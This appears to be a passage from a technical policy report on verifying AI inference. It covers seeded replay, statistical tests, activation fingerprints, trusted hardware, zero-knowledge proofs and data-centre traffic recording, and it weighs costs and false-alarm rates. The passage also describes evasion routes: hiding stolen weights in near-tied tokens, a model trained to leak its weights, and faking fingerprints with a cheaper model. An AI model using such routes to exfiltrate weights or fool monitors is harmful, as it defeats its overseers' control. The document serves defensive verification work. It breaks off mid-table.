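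*Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) reports that the slowdown can also fall from 200 times to about 100 under hostile conditions. Rinberg and colleagues had warned that some prompts might produce more near-ties than the ones they tested, and in their introduction they claim a slowdown of at least 100 times. A regulator should plan on a slowdown of 100 times. Long prompts seem to be a smaller problem, since performance declined only slightly with prompts of up to 12,000 tokens.

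The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below $10^{-2}$, or 1%, for the main result, but its introduction gives $10^{-2}$%, or 0.01%. A 1% rate would produce an average of five false flags in a 500-token response, while a 0.01% rate would produce an average of one for every 20 such responses.

The smaller figure is almost certainly correct. The paper's charts show the rate in percent, so the abstract is probably missing a percent sign. The larger figure also conflicts with the paper's formula, which counts each dangerous token at full capacity. If 1% of honest tokens were dangerous, they alone would account for 1% of the capacity, twice the reported ceiling.

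The smaller rate, 0.01%, is per token and counts only tokens classed as dangerous. The main result allows up to another 0.5% of tokens to be classed as suspicious, or two or three in a 500-token response. Even at 0.01%, a provider that raised an alarm at every dangerous token would constantly raise false alarms on a busy service, so it has to combine evidence from many tokens. A contract clause that requires only "a false-positive rate below 1%" doesn't specify whether the rate applies to tokens, responses or alarms.

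Rinberg and colleagues suggest limiting what a thief could hide by having the inference server choose among nearly tied tokens with a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. The checker would then know which token to expect. This would take a little extra computation on the server, whereas the basic method needs no change to how the server generates text.

### Finding a compressed model or a bug

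A provider can save money by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, a form of compression called quantization. The model then needs about a quarter of the memory but gives slightly different answers. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether replays could detect this and other departures from the specification. They ran three open models on 2,000 prompts in several correct and faulty set-ups, then compared the average gap in batches of tokens.

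Their method, Token-DiFR, detected 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs of text, with a score above 0.999. The score is the chance that a batch from the compressed model looks worse than a batch from an honest provider, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the hardest of the three models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the researchers also calculated a stricter score that counts only thresholds with a false-positive rate below 1%. On this measure, the method scored 0.977 at 300 tokens and was practically perfect at 1,000. A regulator that could fine a provider should use the stricter measure, and even 1,000 tokens is a very small sample.

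Even a compressed model usually picks the same token as the original. With 4-bit quantization, 92–93% of tokens matched, and a matching token gives the checker almost no information. Smaller changes therefore take more text to detect. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method needed between 3,000 and 10,000 tokens to reliably detect 8-bit compression of the model's working memory. A few thousand tokens were enough to reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0 when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider, but otherwise even 10,000 were not enough.

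Detection also depends on how the checker combines the scores. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that made the model choose at random between its top two candidates 1% of the time. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average gap did not reveal the bug, but when they counted only the very largest gaps, they detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. They recommend running several such tests in parallel, which takes little extra computation once the replay is done.

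Recording the seed makes deception much harder. A simpler check needs no seed and measures only how probable the text is under the genuine model. In one test, researchers changed a single setting on a compressed model, and the simpler check performed little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the compression.

The hardest part for a regulator may be deciding which set-ups count as honest. One set-up ran the correct Qwen model at full precision but with different serving software, and only 95% of its tokens matched. With the working memory compressed, 96% did. A checker that accepted the first set-up would struggle to reject the second. Karvonen and colleagues left the different software out of their honest baseline and said users should decide whether to accept such differences. A legal standard can't leave that to each user, so it should name a reference implementation and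 state how far a provider may depart from it.

A small field test had the same problem. In November 2025 the team checked five companies that served Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using a temperature of zero so that they didn't need a seed. The results for Groq and SiliconFlow were consistent with what they advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older format for presenting conversations to the model, which probably explained much of their difference. A customer might reasonably want to know about the older format, but it isn't evidence that either company was serving a cheaper model.

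Karvonen and colleagues also developed a more sensitive method, Activation-DiFR, in which the provider records a compressed trace of the model's internal calculations. It detected 4-bit quantization using just two tokens. But the provider has to modify its software to record the traces, and like other such traces, they would do little to help investigate stolen weights.

### What limits a mandate

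Many providers speed up their services with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Rinberg and colleagues say this often makes generation 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast. It also complicates a replay, because the result depends on the draft model and the acceptance rule as well as the seed. Neither team tested speculative decoding, partly because vLLM did not support it natively at the time. vLLM has since added native support, and Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured several variants running on it in *Speculative Decoding*.

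Karvonen and colleagues sketch a solution for one variant. The inference server would record whether each token was an accepted proposal, a replacement or an extra token, and the checker would run both models. Other variants need their own versions of this solution, and some accept any proposal that is likely enough, which would give an intruder more choices. A mandate should require providers to measure the leakage for the variant they use, because the published figures come from tests of a different process.

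Customers can often choose the temperature and other sampling settings. The provider has to log these settings for every request, because a replay with the wrong ones will produce false mismatches. Both teams ran their main tests with a single combination of settings, a temperature of 1 with sampling limited to the 50 most likely tokens and to those that made up 95% of the probability. A provider that offers a wider range of settings would need to calibrate the check across that range.

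Karvonen and colleagues want providers to let customers set the seed, so that customers can replay their own responses. Rinberg and colleagues advise against this because someone who controls the randomness can influence which tokens pass the check. A provider could meet both aims by choosing the seed on a trusted machine and disclosing it after sending the response. The provider would lose the stricter limits that depend on a secret seed, but the general limit would still hold because it already assumes that the recipient knows the seed.

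The checker's sampling software also has to match the provider's. When Ollama, a program for running open models, has only one candidate left after filtering, it picks that token without drawing a random number. A checker that drew one anyway would then use the wrong random numbers for the rest of the response and find false mismatches. This is why the log has to include the software version, and why Karvonen and colleagues want providers of open models to adopt a standard sampling method.

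Neither paper tested a frontier-scale model. At 16 bits per weight, Qwen3-30B-A3B takes up about 60 GB, compared with 1 TB for the model Rinberg and colleagues use as their illustration. A larger model may run across many more processors, and a large service may use several types at once. Both can increase the number of benign mismatches. The provider can measure the increase by replaying its own honest traffic, so the lack of frontier tests is a good reason for a trial period before any penalties apply, but not a strong reason to think the method would fail.

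Better calibration can't help if someone has trained the model to put pieces of its weights into its responses. Once the provider approves that version as the reference, a replay will reproduce the leak and every token will match. A rule that requires replays must also control who can change the reference model and how the provider tests it before approval.

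## Checks that customers, auditors and rival states can run

Replay, as Rinberg and colleagues designed it, protects an honest owner from an intruder on one of its servers, but people who distrust the owner can't rely on it. A provider that secretly served a cheaper model could replay its responses on that same model, and almost every token would match.

An outside checker could verify a closed model's outputs if it had a copy of the weights, but the owner would have to trust the checker's staff, buildings and suppliers as much as its own to keep that copy safe. Strict security rules may also forbid sharing the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of controls for RAND's highest security level, prohibits external network connections to the systems on which a developer trains and runs its model, so an auditor could not log in from outside to run checks or take a copy of the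 weights.

Researchers have proposed several ways around this conflict. The proposals differ in how much the checker must see and whom they must trust. In general, letting the checker see less weakens the result or makes the check take more resources.

### What customers can test from outside

A customer normally sees only the text of the provider's responses. A single response is weak evidence of which model produced it, because the advertised model can answer the same prompt in many ways. But a customer can send a set of prompts many times to both the provider and a trusted copy of the advertised model, then compare the two sets of responses.

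Gao, Liang and Guestrin turned this idea into a statistical method in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried a version that measures the distance between the two collections like this:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are responses from the provider, $y$ and $y'$ are responses from the trusted copy, and $k$ counts the positions at which two responses have the same token. $E$ is the average over many pairs. The formula compares how similar responses from the same source are with how similar responses from different sources are.

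Suppose the prompt asks for the name of a fruit. The genuine model answers "apple" 60% of the time and "pear" 40%, while a substitute answers "apple" 80% and "pear" 20%. Two answers from the genuine model match with probability 0.52, two from the substitute with probability 0.68, and one from each with probability 0.56. The distance is 0.52 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. It would be zero if the provider served the genuine model.

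Chance alone produces some distance between two samples, even when they come from the same source. The tester therefore pools all the responses, splits them at random into two new collections and recalculates the distance. The tester repeats this many times (1,000 in Cai and colleagues' experiments). If fewer than 5% of the shuffled distances are at least as large as the original, the tester concludes that the two sources differ.

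In the summer of 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied their test to 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. These differences don't prove that providers were cheating, because serving software can also cause them. Cai and colleagues sometimes measured large distances between copies of the same model, even at a provider they considered reputable. Karvonen and colleagues' field test suggested that an outdated conversation format can cause differences too.

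The test can also miss deliberate changes. Cai and colleagues ran it on short responses to 25 prompts taken from Wikipedia in several languages. When a provider replaced one of three smaller models with a compressed version, the test detected the change less than 20% of the time, and usually closer to 5%. Its false alarm rate is also 5%, so it usually did little better than chance. It worked better on models with 70 billion parameters, but only if the provider substituted the compressed version often. When 20% of the responses came from the compressed version, the detection rate again fell to about 5%.

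Other tests that use only the text have similar trouble. Earlier classifiers could tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models in the same family with about 80%. But when Cai and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier to separate four models from their compressed versions, accuracy stayed around 50%, the same as guessing. Asking a model what it is also helps little. The models Cai and colleagues questioned could often name their family and developer, but fewer than 5% of their answers about size or compression were reliable. A provider can also instruct a model to give another name.

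Some services return token probabilities along with the text. A customer can compare them directly with those from a trusted copy, which is much better evidence than an estimate from many samples. But in March 2025, four of the eleven services that Cai and colleagues surveyed returned no probabilities, and two more returned the probability of only a single token. Probabilities can also reveal things about a model that its owner wants to keep secret, and several providers had restricted related features after researchers used them to reconstruct a model's full scores.

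A regulator could use these tests to decide which providers to audit. It shouldn't fine a provider based only on a failed test, because the result doesn't show whether the provider used a cheaper model or different software. A dishonest provider may also pass by recognising well-known test questions and answering those with the genuine model. The tests offer little protection against weight theft, because they look for overall patterns and can't establish which token a server should have chosen in a particular response.

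### Fingerprints of the calculation

An auditor with legal or contractual powers can ask the provider for more than the output text. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) proposes that the provider record a compact fingerprint of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that pass from layer to layer. Storing all the activations would take too much space, so TOPLOC keeps only the last layer's largest values, which rounding affects least.

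TOPLOC then saves more space by storing a formula in place of the chosen values and their positions in the list of activations. The positions would take more room to store than the values. Each value and its position form a point, and just as two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola, a larger set determines a longer formula of the same kind. TOPLOC stores the coefficients of the formula that passes through all the chosen points. The auditor runs the genuine model once over the prompt and finished response, finds the largest values, and checks whether the stored formula gives nearly the same numbers at those positions.

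In tests on three models and thousands of responses, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. It also tolerated differences between processors. Ong and colleagues report that checking can be up to 100 times as fast as generating the text.

The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about eight bytes per token, which is tiny compared with the activations but roughly twice the size of the text. The illustrative service that sends out 1,000 GB a day would produce about two terabytes of fingerprints. Sending them all to an outside auditor would triple the traffic that an egress limit has to control. The provider should therefore store the fingerprints and release only those the auditor selects.

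The auditor still needs a full copy of the weights, so the method suits open-weight models best. Like the traces that Karvonen and colleagues criticised, it also doesn't show how the provider chose the words. A provider could write a response with a cheaper model, then run the advertised model over it once to get a genuine fingerprint. This would take little computation, because it uses the same quick pass as the auditor's check. Ong and colleagues list speculative decoding and sampling among the method's limitations, along with 8-bit calculation and compression of the model's working memory.

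### Hardware that vouches for its software

One way to check a closed model without its weights leaving the provider is to run it in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor that shields code and data from the machine's own operator. When the program starts, the hardware computes a hash, a short code that changes if any of the loaded data changes but doesn't reveal that data. The hardware signs the hash with a secret key, producing a signed statement called an attestation. The auditor then compares the signed hash with the hash of the approved software and model.

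The auditor never sees the weights and doesn't have to trust the provider, but does have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Attestation also identifies the software without showing that it is free of flaws, so an approved program with a bug will still pass the check.

Ansari examined documentation dated May 2026 from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that none of them offered attested responses through its model service. The technology already exists: Google rents out machines with TEEs, and Nvidia documents them for two generations of its AI processors. Ansari expects that the four companies could offer attested responses within two or three years, and he attributes the delay to product decisions. A separate mechanism would attach a certificate to every response, tying it to the prompt, the weights and the hardware, but it exists only in research, and he puts it five to ten years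 away.

Running a whole model inside a TEE can also be slow. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small image model inside a TEE on an ordinary processor. The job took 211 seconds, compared with the usual 7 seconds on a graphics processor. Larger language models didn't fit in the TEE's 16 GB of protected memory. TEEs on graphics processors should avoid much of this slowdown, but not every provider has them.

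### Checking a few layers at a time

Jin and colleagues avoid the memory limit with a system called AFTUNE. The provider runs the model on its usual hardware and divides the layers into blocks. For each response, it stores the activations at the boundaries between blocks. It immediately sends the customer hashes of these activations, so it can't change the records later. The customer then picks a block. A TEE at the provider's site loads only those layers, recomputes the block from its stored input, and compares the result with the stored output. The customer learns whether the block passed but never sees the weights.

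If a provider has swapped the whole model, every block will be wrong, so checking one is enough. If it has altered one block out of ten, a customer who checks one at random has a 10% chance of finding it. The customer can improve the odds by checking more blocks or more responses, and the provider doesn't know in advance which ones the customer will check.

For two language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, keeping the records slowed responses by 4–15%. The records took up 0.8–3.8 MB per request, and the TEE needed 6–27 seconds to check a block. If the average response has 600 tokens, the service in the illustration answers over 400 million requests a day. At 0.88 MB per request, it would generate about 370 TB of records daily, compared with one terabyte of text. It could delete most of the records once the auditor had made the day's selection, so a rule should set a short deadline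 for that selection.

Numerical precision is another weakness. With the usual 16-bit numbers, ordinary rounding differences between the graphics processor and the TEE were large enough to hide some deliberate changes to the activations. Jin and colleagues recommend at least 32-bit numbers for checking responses, although they note that a provider would struggle to work out such changes while a customer was waiting. Their default setting was 16-bit, so the slowdown at the precision they recommend would probably be larger than 4–15%. Precision matters less to a customer who is only worried about being given a cheaper model, because replacing the model causes much larger discrepancies.

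The scheme depends on the model hash that the provider published at the start. A check can show that the provider is still serving the model with that hash, but not that this model is the one it advertised or the one safety evaluators tested. A regulator could solve this by requiring evaluators to record the hash of every model they examine.

### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that a particular model produced a particular response. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, which works much like a hash. It then computes a proof for each response, which anyone can check against the commitment without seeing the weights or trusting the provider or its chips.

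The proof takes a lot of computing time to make. Jin and colleagues cite an earlier system that needed up to 15 minutes per token for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving a 600-token response would take more than six days.

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) made a large advance by proving complete responses, where earlier work had covered single tokens or isolated parts of the calculation. The system proves that the finished sequence is correct, which takes less work than encoding the token-by-token process in the proof. It proved about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 86 for Gemma 3, a more recent open model from Google. Gailly and colleagues say this is 20 to 60 times as fast as the previous best. Checking a proof took between 1 and 3.7 seconds, and spreading the work across several machines raised the top rate to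 1,855 tokens a minute.

The illustrative service produces about 174 million tokens a minute, nearly 94,000 times that top rate. It could prove only a sample of its responses. If customers chose one response in 10,000 at random, the service would need about nine times the top rate. That multiple understates the difficulty, because a frontier model does far more calculation per token than GPT-2, and the proof has to cover all of it. Ong and colleagues estimate that such proofs generally take 100 to 10,000 times as much computation as the original task, though they wrote before DeepProve appeared. Ansari estimates that proofs for frontier models are still five to ten years away.

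Providers may also have to change the model. Ong and colleagues note that most proof systems require a model to be rewritten in a restricted mathematical form. They say this can reduce the model's quality and prevents providers from using their usual fast software. Gailly and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy. Even so, a proof about a rewritten model helps a customer only if the provider serves that version.

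### Exact recomputation between rivals

Governments that agreed to limit AI development would find it harder to check each other's compliance, because neither would willingly hand over its weights or trust the other's chips. They would also need to check more than a customer does, since even a perfect match on every declared response would not rule out undeclared work in a data centre. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on verifying such agreements, argues that totals such as the computing power used for training give little protection against secret development.

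A state caught with a mismatch could blame rounding differences on the hardware. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that this excuse can usually be ruled out. Cankaya ran ordinary serving software, without its special modes for repeatable outputs, and got bit-identical results whenever the conditions were the same. The differences were predictable results of conditions that nobody had recorded.

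To reproduce a response exactly, a checker needs to know:

- the model of processor
- the exact weights, in the compressed form the provider used
- how the provider split the work among processors
- the versions of all the software
- the batch size, meaning how many requests the processors handled together at each step

Only the last of these changes constantly, and logging it takes one whole number per step. If the server reads new prompts and writes responses in the same step, it has to log a few more details. The log also has to include the seed and sampling settings, as in any replay.

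The method worked for models from several families, including Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek and GLM. The exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, unpacked compressed weights with routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. These routines have become rare, and an agreement could ban them.

A checker doesn't need the other side's processors. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary CPUs and imitates every rounding step of an Nvidia chip. For one part of a small Qwen model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values without error. He has not yet extended it to mixture-of-experts models, which include most frontier models, or to chips from other makers.

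The imitation is slow, but a checker needs to run it on only a sample of responses. Cankaya calculates that checking 3,200 random responses a day would give a 96% chance of catching a state that misreported one in a thousand. With responses of typical length and a model with 100 billion active parameters, this would occupy about 3 CPUs. His pessimistic case, with ten times as many responses and much longer texts, would occupy 275. He adds that both figures should probably be multiplied by at least ten. The larger figure also seems to omit an allowance for idle time that the smaller one includes. With both corrections, the range is roughly 30 to 4,600 CPUs, which is still modest for a government.

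If every honest token matches exactly, the checker no longer has to tolerate the near-ties that leave room for hidden data. Rounding can also help expose a data centre that secretly adds its own work to a batch, because the change in batch size often alters the last digits of the declared results. But in Cankaya's tests, batch size made no difference when the model was reading texts of more than about 4,000 tokens.

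DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has released routines that give the same result at any batch size. A company checking its own servers would welcome them because it would no longer need to log batch sizes, but an inspector looking for undeclared work might want to forbid them because they remove the evidence of batch size from the outputs.

### Recording everything that leaves a data centre

Exact recomputation tests only what a state has declared, so inspectors also need a record that the state can't edit to find what it has left out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, whose first author is also Cankaya, proposes putting a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device computes hashes of the traffic and sends only those to the inspectors, while the state keeps the full data. Later the inspectors pick a hash at random, and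 the state has to produce the matching data and replay it in a separate secure facility. If the state can't account for the traffic, it has probably hidden something.

Optical splitters, which are passive pieces of glass, give both sides a copy of the same light signal. Each side can then check what the other's equipment is doing without having to trust its electronics. When the device needs random numbers, both sides contribute to them and neither can control the result.

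Hashes can still leak information if they cover too little text. If each hash covered a single token, an inspector could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in a model's vocabulary and find the one that matches. The proposal therefore suggests sending at least ten tokens in each message.

For a data centre with 100,000 processors, the inspectors would have to store about 200 petabytes of hashes a year (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). The state would have to store about 1,260 petabytes of data, on hard drives costing around €22.5 million, which is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Both storage figures assume a separate message and hash for every token, which is very wasteful.

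If the replay has to tolerate rounding differences, the largest remaining leak is through the model's responses. Exact recomputation would close most of that leak. By comparison, the proposal estimates that a state could signal only about one kilobit a day through responses cut short by apparent hardware failures.

Nobody has built the device yet. A software simulation handled about 5 megabytes a second, and the full system would need to handle about 40 gigabytes a second, some 8,000 times as much. Commercial equipment already does similar work at high speeds, so engineers can probably close this gap. The physical assumptions are more troubling, because inspectors have to be sure that the data centre has no hidden cable or radio link and that the state has no other data centre they don't know about.

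### Limiting what nobody can explain

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a design that also records commitments to all the traffic but replaces the pass-or-fail comparison with a measure of how predictable an output is. Inspectors choose an output at random, and the state has to show that a permitted computation would have predicted it from the recorded inputs. The better the prediction, the less unexplained information the output can contain.

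The part of an output that a recomputation doesn't explain can be measured in bits. If the recomputation gave a token the probability $p$, the token carries $-\log_2 p$ unexplained bits. That is zero bits for a token predicted with certainty and one bit for a token predicted with probability one-half. If a response has 600 tokens and the recomputation gave each of them a probability of 98%, about 17 bits are unexplained. At 99.9%, less than one bit is. Any results a state smuggled out would have to fit into the unexplained bits, so inspectors don't have to guess how it might cheat.

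The design also offers three ways to carry out the recomputation while keeping the weights secret. The state can run it on its own machines inside an enclosure that the inspectors control, or the inspectors can run it on their machines inside an enclosure that the state controls. In either case, the enclosure has to stop the weights from leaving. The third option is a zero-knowledge proof, which is cleaner but too slow for now. The design is still an architecture with a sketched plan for a prototype, so nobody has measured its costs.

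The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* is stricter about where this can happen. In its design, confidential data never leaves the monitored building, even in encrypted form. The design would suit a government that fears its rival may one day break the encryption. It would also fit better with the ban on outside connections in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, since only the agreed results would have to leave.

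Traffic records can't detect secret work whose results stay inside the building. Power meters might help, because undeclared computing also uses electricity. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that a meter alone gives only a loose limit on hidden work. Inspectors could tighten it by running the declared work on their own machines and measuring the energy it needs. But energy use also depends on the chip, its internal software and its cooling, so measurements from the two sites will never agree exactly. The meter also can't show what kind of calculation the hidden work involved. A state could exaggerate how much computing its declared work required, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns, and use the difference for something else.

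### How ready these methods are

Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy gives the broadest view of what a regulator could ask for today. It covers 20 mechanisms for governing models in use. At least one major provider already runs the technology behind 15 of them commercially, mostly mechanisms such as usage meters, customer accounts, output filters and rate limits. The 15 don't include attestation, zero-knowledge proofs or certificates for each response, the three of the 20 that would show which model produced an output.

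Ansari also rated how well each of the 20 mechanisms would work against different adversaries. Against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, he rated 17 inadequate and found that the other three (attestation, signatures on a model's reasoning and tool use, and rate limits) offered only partial protection. Most of the mechanisms depend on the company that operates the service, and a state with its own servers can switch them off. The more relevant case for a domestic regulator is a moderately capable company that misreports its model, and against that adversary he rated attestation adequate.

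The ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater assessed seven of the mechanisms and gave five of them the same rating. The list also omits seeded replay, exact recomputation and the recording of network traffic, so its discouraging result for states doesn't apply to those methods. They were designed for checking an uncooperative government, but they work only if that government has agreed to let inspectors into its data centres.

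The table compares the methods. "CPUs" are ordinary processors. The figures come from different models and workloads, so they indicate scale but don't support a ranking.

| Checker | Method | Access to weights | Cost | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Statistical test of responses | Needs a trusted reference copy | Repeated queries, plus running the reference | The service differs from the reference, but not why |
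| Customer | Comparison of token probabilities | Needs a trusted reference copy | Few queries, if the service returns probabilities | The service's calculations differ from the reference |
| Auditor | Activation fingerprints (Ong and colleagues) | Full copy | 258 bytes per 32 tokens; checks up to 100 times as fast as generation | The stated model processed the text, but may not have written it |
| Auditor | Attestation | None | Special hardware; slowdown varies widely | Which software and model the machine loaded |
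| Customer or auditor | Sampled blocks (Jin and colleagues) | None; a TEE at the provider's site reads them | 4–15% slower responses; 0.8–3.8 MB per request | The sampled layers match the model the provider committed to |
| Customer or auditor | Zero-knowledge proof (Gailly and colleagues) | None | 86–174 tokens a minute on small models, or up to 1,855 across several machines | The committed model produced the response |
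| Rival state | Exact recomputation (Cankaya) | Exact copy, possibly inside a guarded enclosure | Roughly 30 to 4,600 CPUs | The declared model, software and hardware produced exactly this output |
| Rival state | Recording all traffic | None for recording; needed for the replay | About €22.5 million in drives for a year's data from 100,000 processors | The state can't alter its record of what entered and left |
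| Rival state | Limit on unexplained information | None with a proof; otherwise inside a guarded enclosure | Not yet measured | How much undeclared information the outputs could have carried |

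## Setting sampling rates, error rates and leakage limits

A rule that only requires a provider to verify "a sample" of its outputs leaves three numbers unset: how many outputs to verify, how many false alarms are acceptable, and how much data a thief may take before an alarm. The sample can be small, but the other two numbers are harder to set because a check that almost never flags an honest server will also miss slow leaks.

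### How many responses to check

If an intruder has tampered with a share $p$ of the responses, the chance that $n$ random checks include at least one of them is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Rinberg and colleagues calculate that when 1% of responses are tampered with, about 460 checks give a 99% chance of including at least one tampered response. Including at least 100 tampered responses with the same confidence takes 12,460 checks.

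The formula doesn't include the size of the service, so a small service would need as many checks as a large one. The illustrative service sends 1 TB of text a day, or 500 million messages at 2 KB each. It would check about one message in a million to reach 460 checks, or one in 40,000 to reach 12,460. A rule shouldn't set a percentage, because a 1% requirement would mean 5 million replays a day for this service and only 50 for one that sends 5,000 messages a day.

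A thief can tamper with fewer messages, but then the theft takes longer. If the provider sends 500 million messages a day, one in a million is 500 messages, which could hold at most 1 MB of stolen data. Stealing a 1 TB model at that speed would take about 2,700 years. The chance of checking a tampered message depends on how many the whole theft needs. Taking 10 GB, or 1% of the model, needs at least 5 million. If the provider checks 460 messages every day, it has a 99% chance of checking at least one of those 5 million, whether the thief sends them in a day or over a year.

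These figures assume that a check always detects a tampered response, which is often untrue. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit for customers in which the auditor poses as an ordinary user and then demands proof of how the provider computed the response. The check detected 42–99% of responses from a smaller substitute model, but only 1.3–10.3% of responses from the right model run at 8-bit instead of 16-bit precision.

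To allow for this, the auditor multiplies $p$ by the share of bad responses that the check detects. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the check detects 1% of those, the auditor needs about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of catching one. If only 1% of responses are bad and the check detects 1% of them, the auditor needs about 46,000 checks for a 99% chance, or one in 11,000 of the large service's messages.

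### What the checks cost

A replay of a short text takes a third to a fifth of the computing power of the original response, so 12,460 replays a day would add less than 0.001% to the large service's computing. If long prompts made every replay take as much computing as the original, the increase would be 0.0025%. At 500 tokens per response, the verification server would check about 72 response tokens a second, which is little work for a machine that can run the model. The main expense is the machine itself. A provider that has bought an isolated server large enough to hold the model might as well use its spare capacity to check more responses.

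An audit uses more resources when the auditor doesn't have the weights. In Guo and colleagues' tests, recording the necessary data reduced the provider's throughput by 0.3–1.0%, and each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original response. At 3,000 audits a day, the proofs would take the same time as generating 1.2 to 2.7 million ordinary responses, or up to about 0.5% of the large service's traffic. The provider would also have to store up to about 1 KB per token, or 250 TB a day, until the deadline for requesting an audit.

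Requiring exact reproducibility could be far more expensive, because the provider would have to slow down all its traffic. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab released routines to stop other requests in a batch from affecting a response. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that they reduced throughput by about 61.5%, so a provider would have needed 2.6 times as many processors. The developers of the serving program SGLang later cut the loss to about 34%, but *CoRun* (2026) measured losses of up to 74% with routines of this kind.

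In principle, making only some responses reproducible reduces throughput less than making all of them reproducible. Under the usual approach the loss can still be large. *LLM-42* (2026) found that one such request in a batch of 11 cut the whole batch's throughput by 56%. It proposes a way to avoid this loss, but the method wouldn't suit a defence against theft, because an intruder could hide data in the responses that aren't reproducible.

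The slowdown from making outputs reproducible may now be falling sharply. Serving programs choose among several fast routines according to how busy they are. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) fix in advance the values that determine this choice. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the programs' own reproducible modes. They tested models of up to 70 billion parameters, so the slowdown for a frontier model is still unknown.

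### Why repeated testing flags honest providers

Karvonen and colleagues report much of their detection performance at a false-positive rate of 1% per batch of tokens. A regulator that tested one batch a day at that rate would have a 97% chance of accusing an honest provider at least once in a year.

The problem is worse when every dangerous token raises an alarm. At the 0.01% rate for Rinberg and colleagues' score, a provider that replayed 12,460 responses a day, each 500 tokens long, would find more than 600 such tokens daily even with no intruder.

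If the threshold is raised until false alarms almost disappear, the test can't detect much. The US standards institute NIST (2023) makes this point about tests for hardware that generates random numbers. In such cases, it suggests using a more sensitive test but not shutting the hardware down at the first failure.

Something similar would work for outputs, but the provider would need a way to combine many weak signs. Rinberg and colleagues left this to the operator because no single rule suits every case: a thief might spread the data across one user's responses, many users' responses or everything from one processor. Their method scores each token, so a law that adopted it would still need to define which combinations of scores trigger an alarm.

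Guo and colleagues reject a provider if four or more of 3,000 daily audits are flagged. If the check wrongly flags one honest response in 100,000, an honest provider has less than a one in 10 million chance of rejection on any day. A provider that cheats on 10% of requests has at least a 30% chance of rejection each day, even if the check flags only 1% of the bad responses, so it would almost certainly be rejected within a month.

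The false-flag rate of one in 100,000 is the weak point, because Guo and colleagues extrapolated it from only a few thousand honest responses, none of which were flagged. With one looser choice of thresholds, their estimate for the model Qwen3-32B rose to six in 100,000. At that rate, the chance of wrongly rejecting an honest provider at least once in a year would rise from about 1 in 80,000 to about 1 in 70. A regulator that intends to fine providers should first ask for a much larger sample of honest responses.

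### A test that can run indefinitely

A daily count resets each day, so a leak that causes one extra flag a day might never reach the limit. The test that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues published in October 2026 accumulates evidence across responses.

The provider first replays responses from a period when it trusts its servers. Depending on the model, 41.2% to 87.2% of honest responses contained at least one mismatch, so the test also considers how close the verifier's top two tokens were at each mismatch. Rounding rarely reverses a wide gap. The researchers defined seven events, from "this response contains any mismatch" to "this response contains a mismatch despite a very wide gap", and calculated an upper limit, $q$, on how often each occurs in honest traffic.

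The evidence for each event starts at 1. After every new response, the monitor multiplies it by

$$1+\lambda(A-q)$$

where $A$ is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. The number $\lambda$ determines how strongly the monitor reacts, and the monitor chooses it using earlier responses only.

Suppose an event occurs in 10% of honest responses and $\lambda$ is 4. A response with the event multiplies the evidence by 4.6, and one without it multiplies the evidence by 0.6. In honest traffic the average multiplier is 0.1 × 4.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. If a leak makes the event occur in half of all responses, the evidence reaches about 160 after ten responses, five of them with the event, and the next event takes it past 200.

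The monitor averages the evidence for the seven events and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. A gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games, without borrowing, has at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching $200, however long they play. Honest traffic likewise has at most a 0.5% chance of ever triggering the alarm, if the limits on honest events are correct. The researchers allow another 0.5% in case they aren't, which brings the total risk of a false alarm to 1%.

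They tested four models, using 1,000 simulated streams of 250 responses for each setting. When the attacker didn't know the seed, the monitor caught every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 responses depending on the model. It raised no false alarms. Attackers who knew the seed were much harder to catch. The table shows the share of their streams that the monitor caught at three leak speeds, measured in bits per token.

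| Model | Slowest leak | Middle leak | Fastest leak |
|---|---|---|---|
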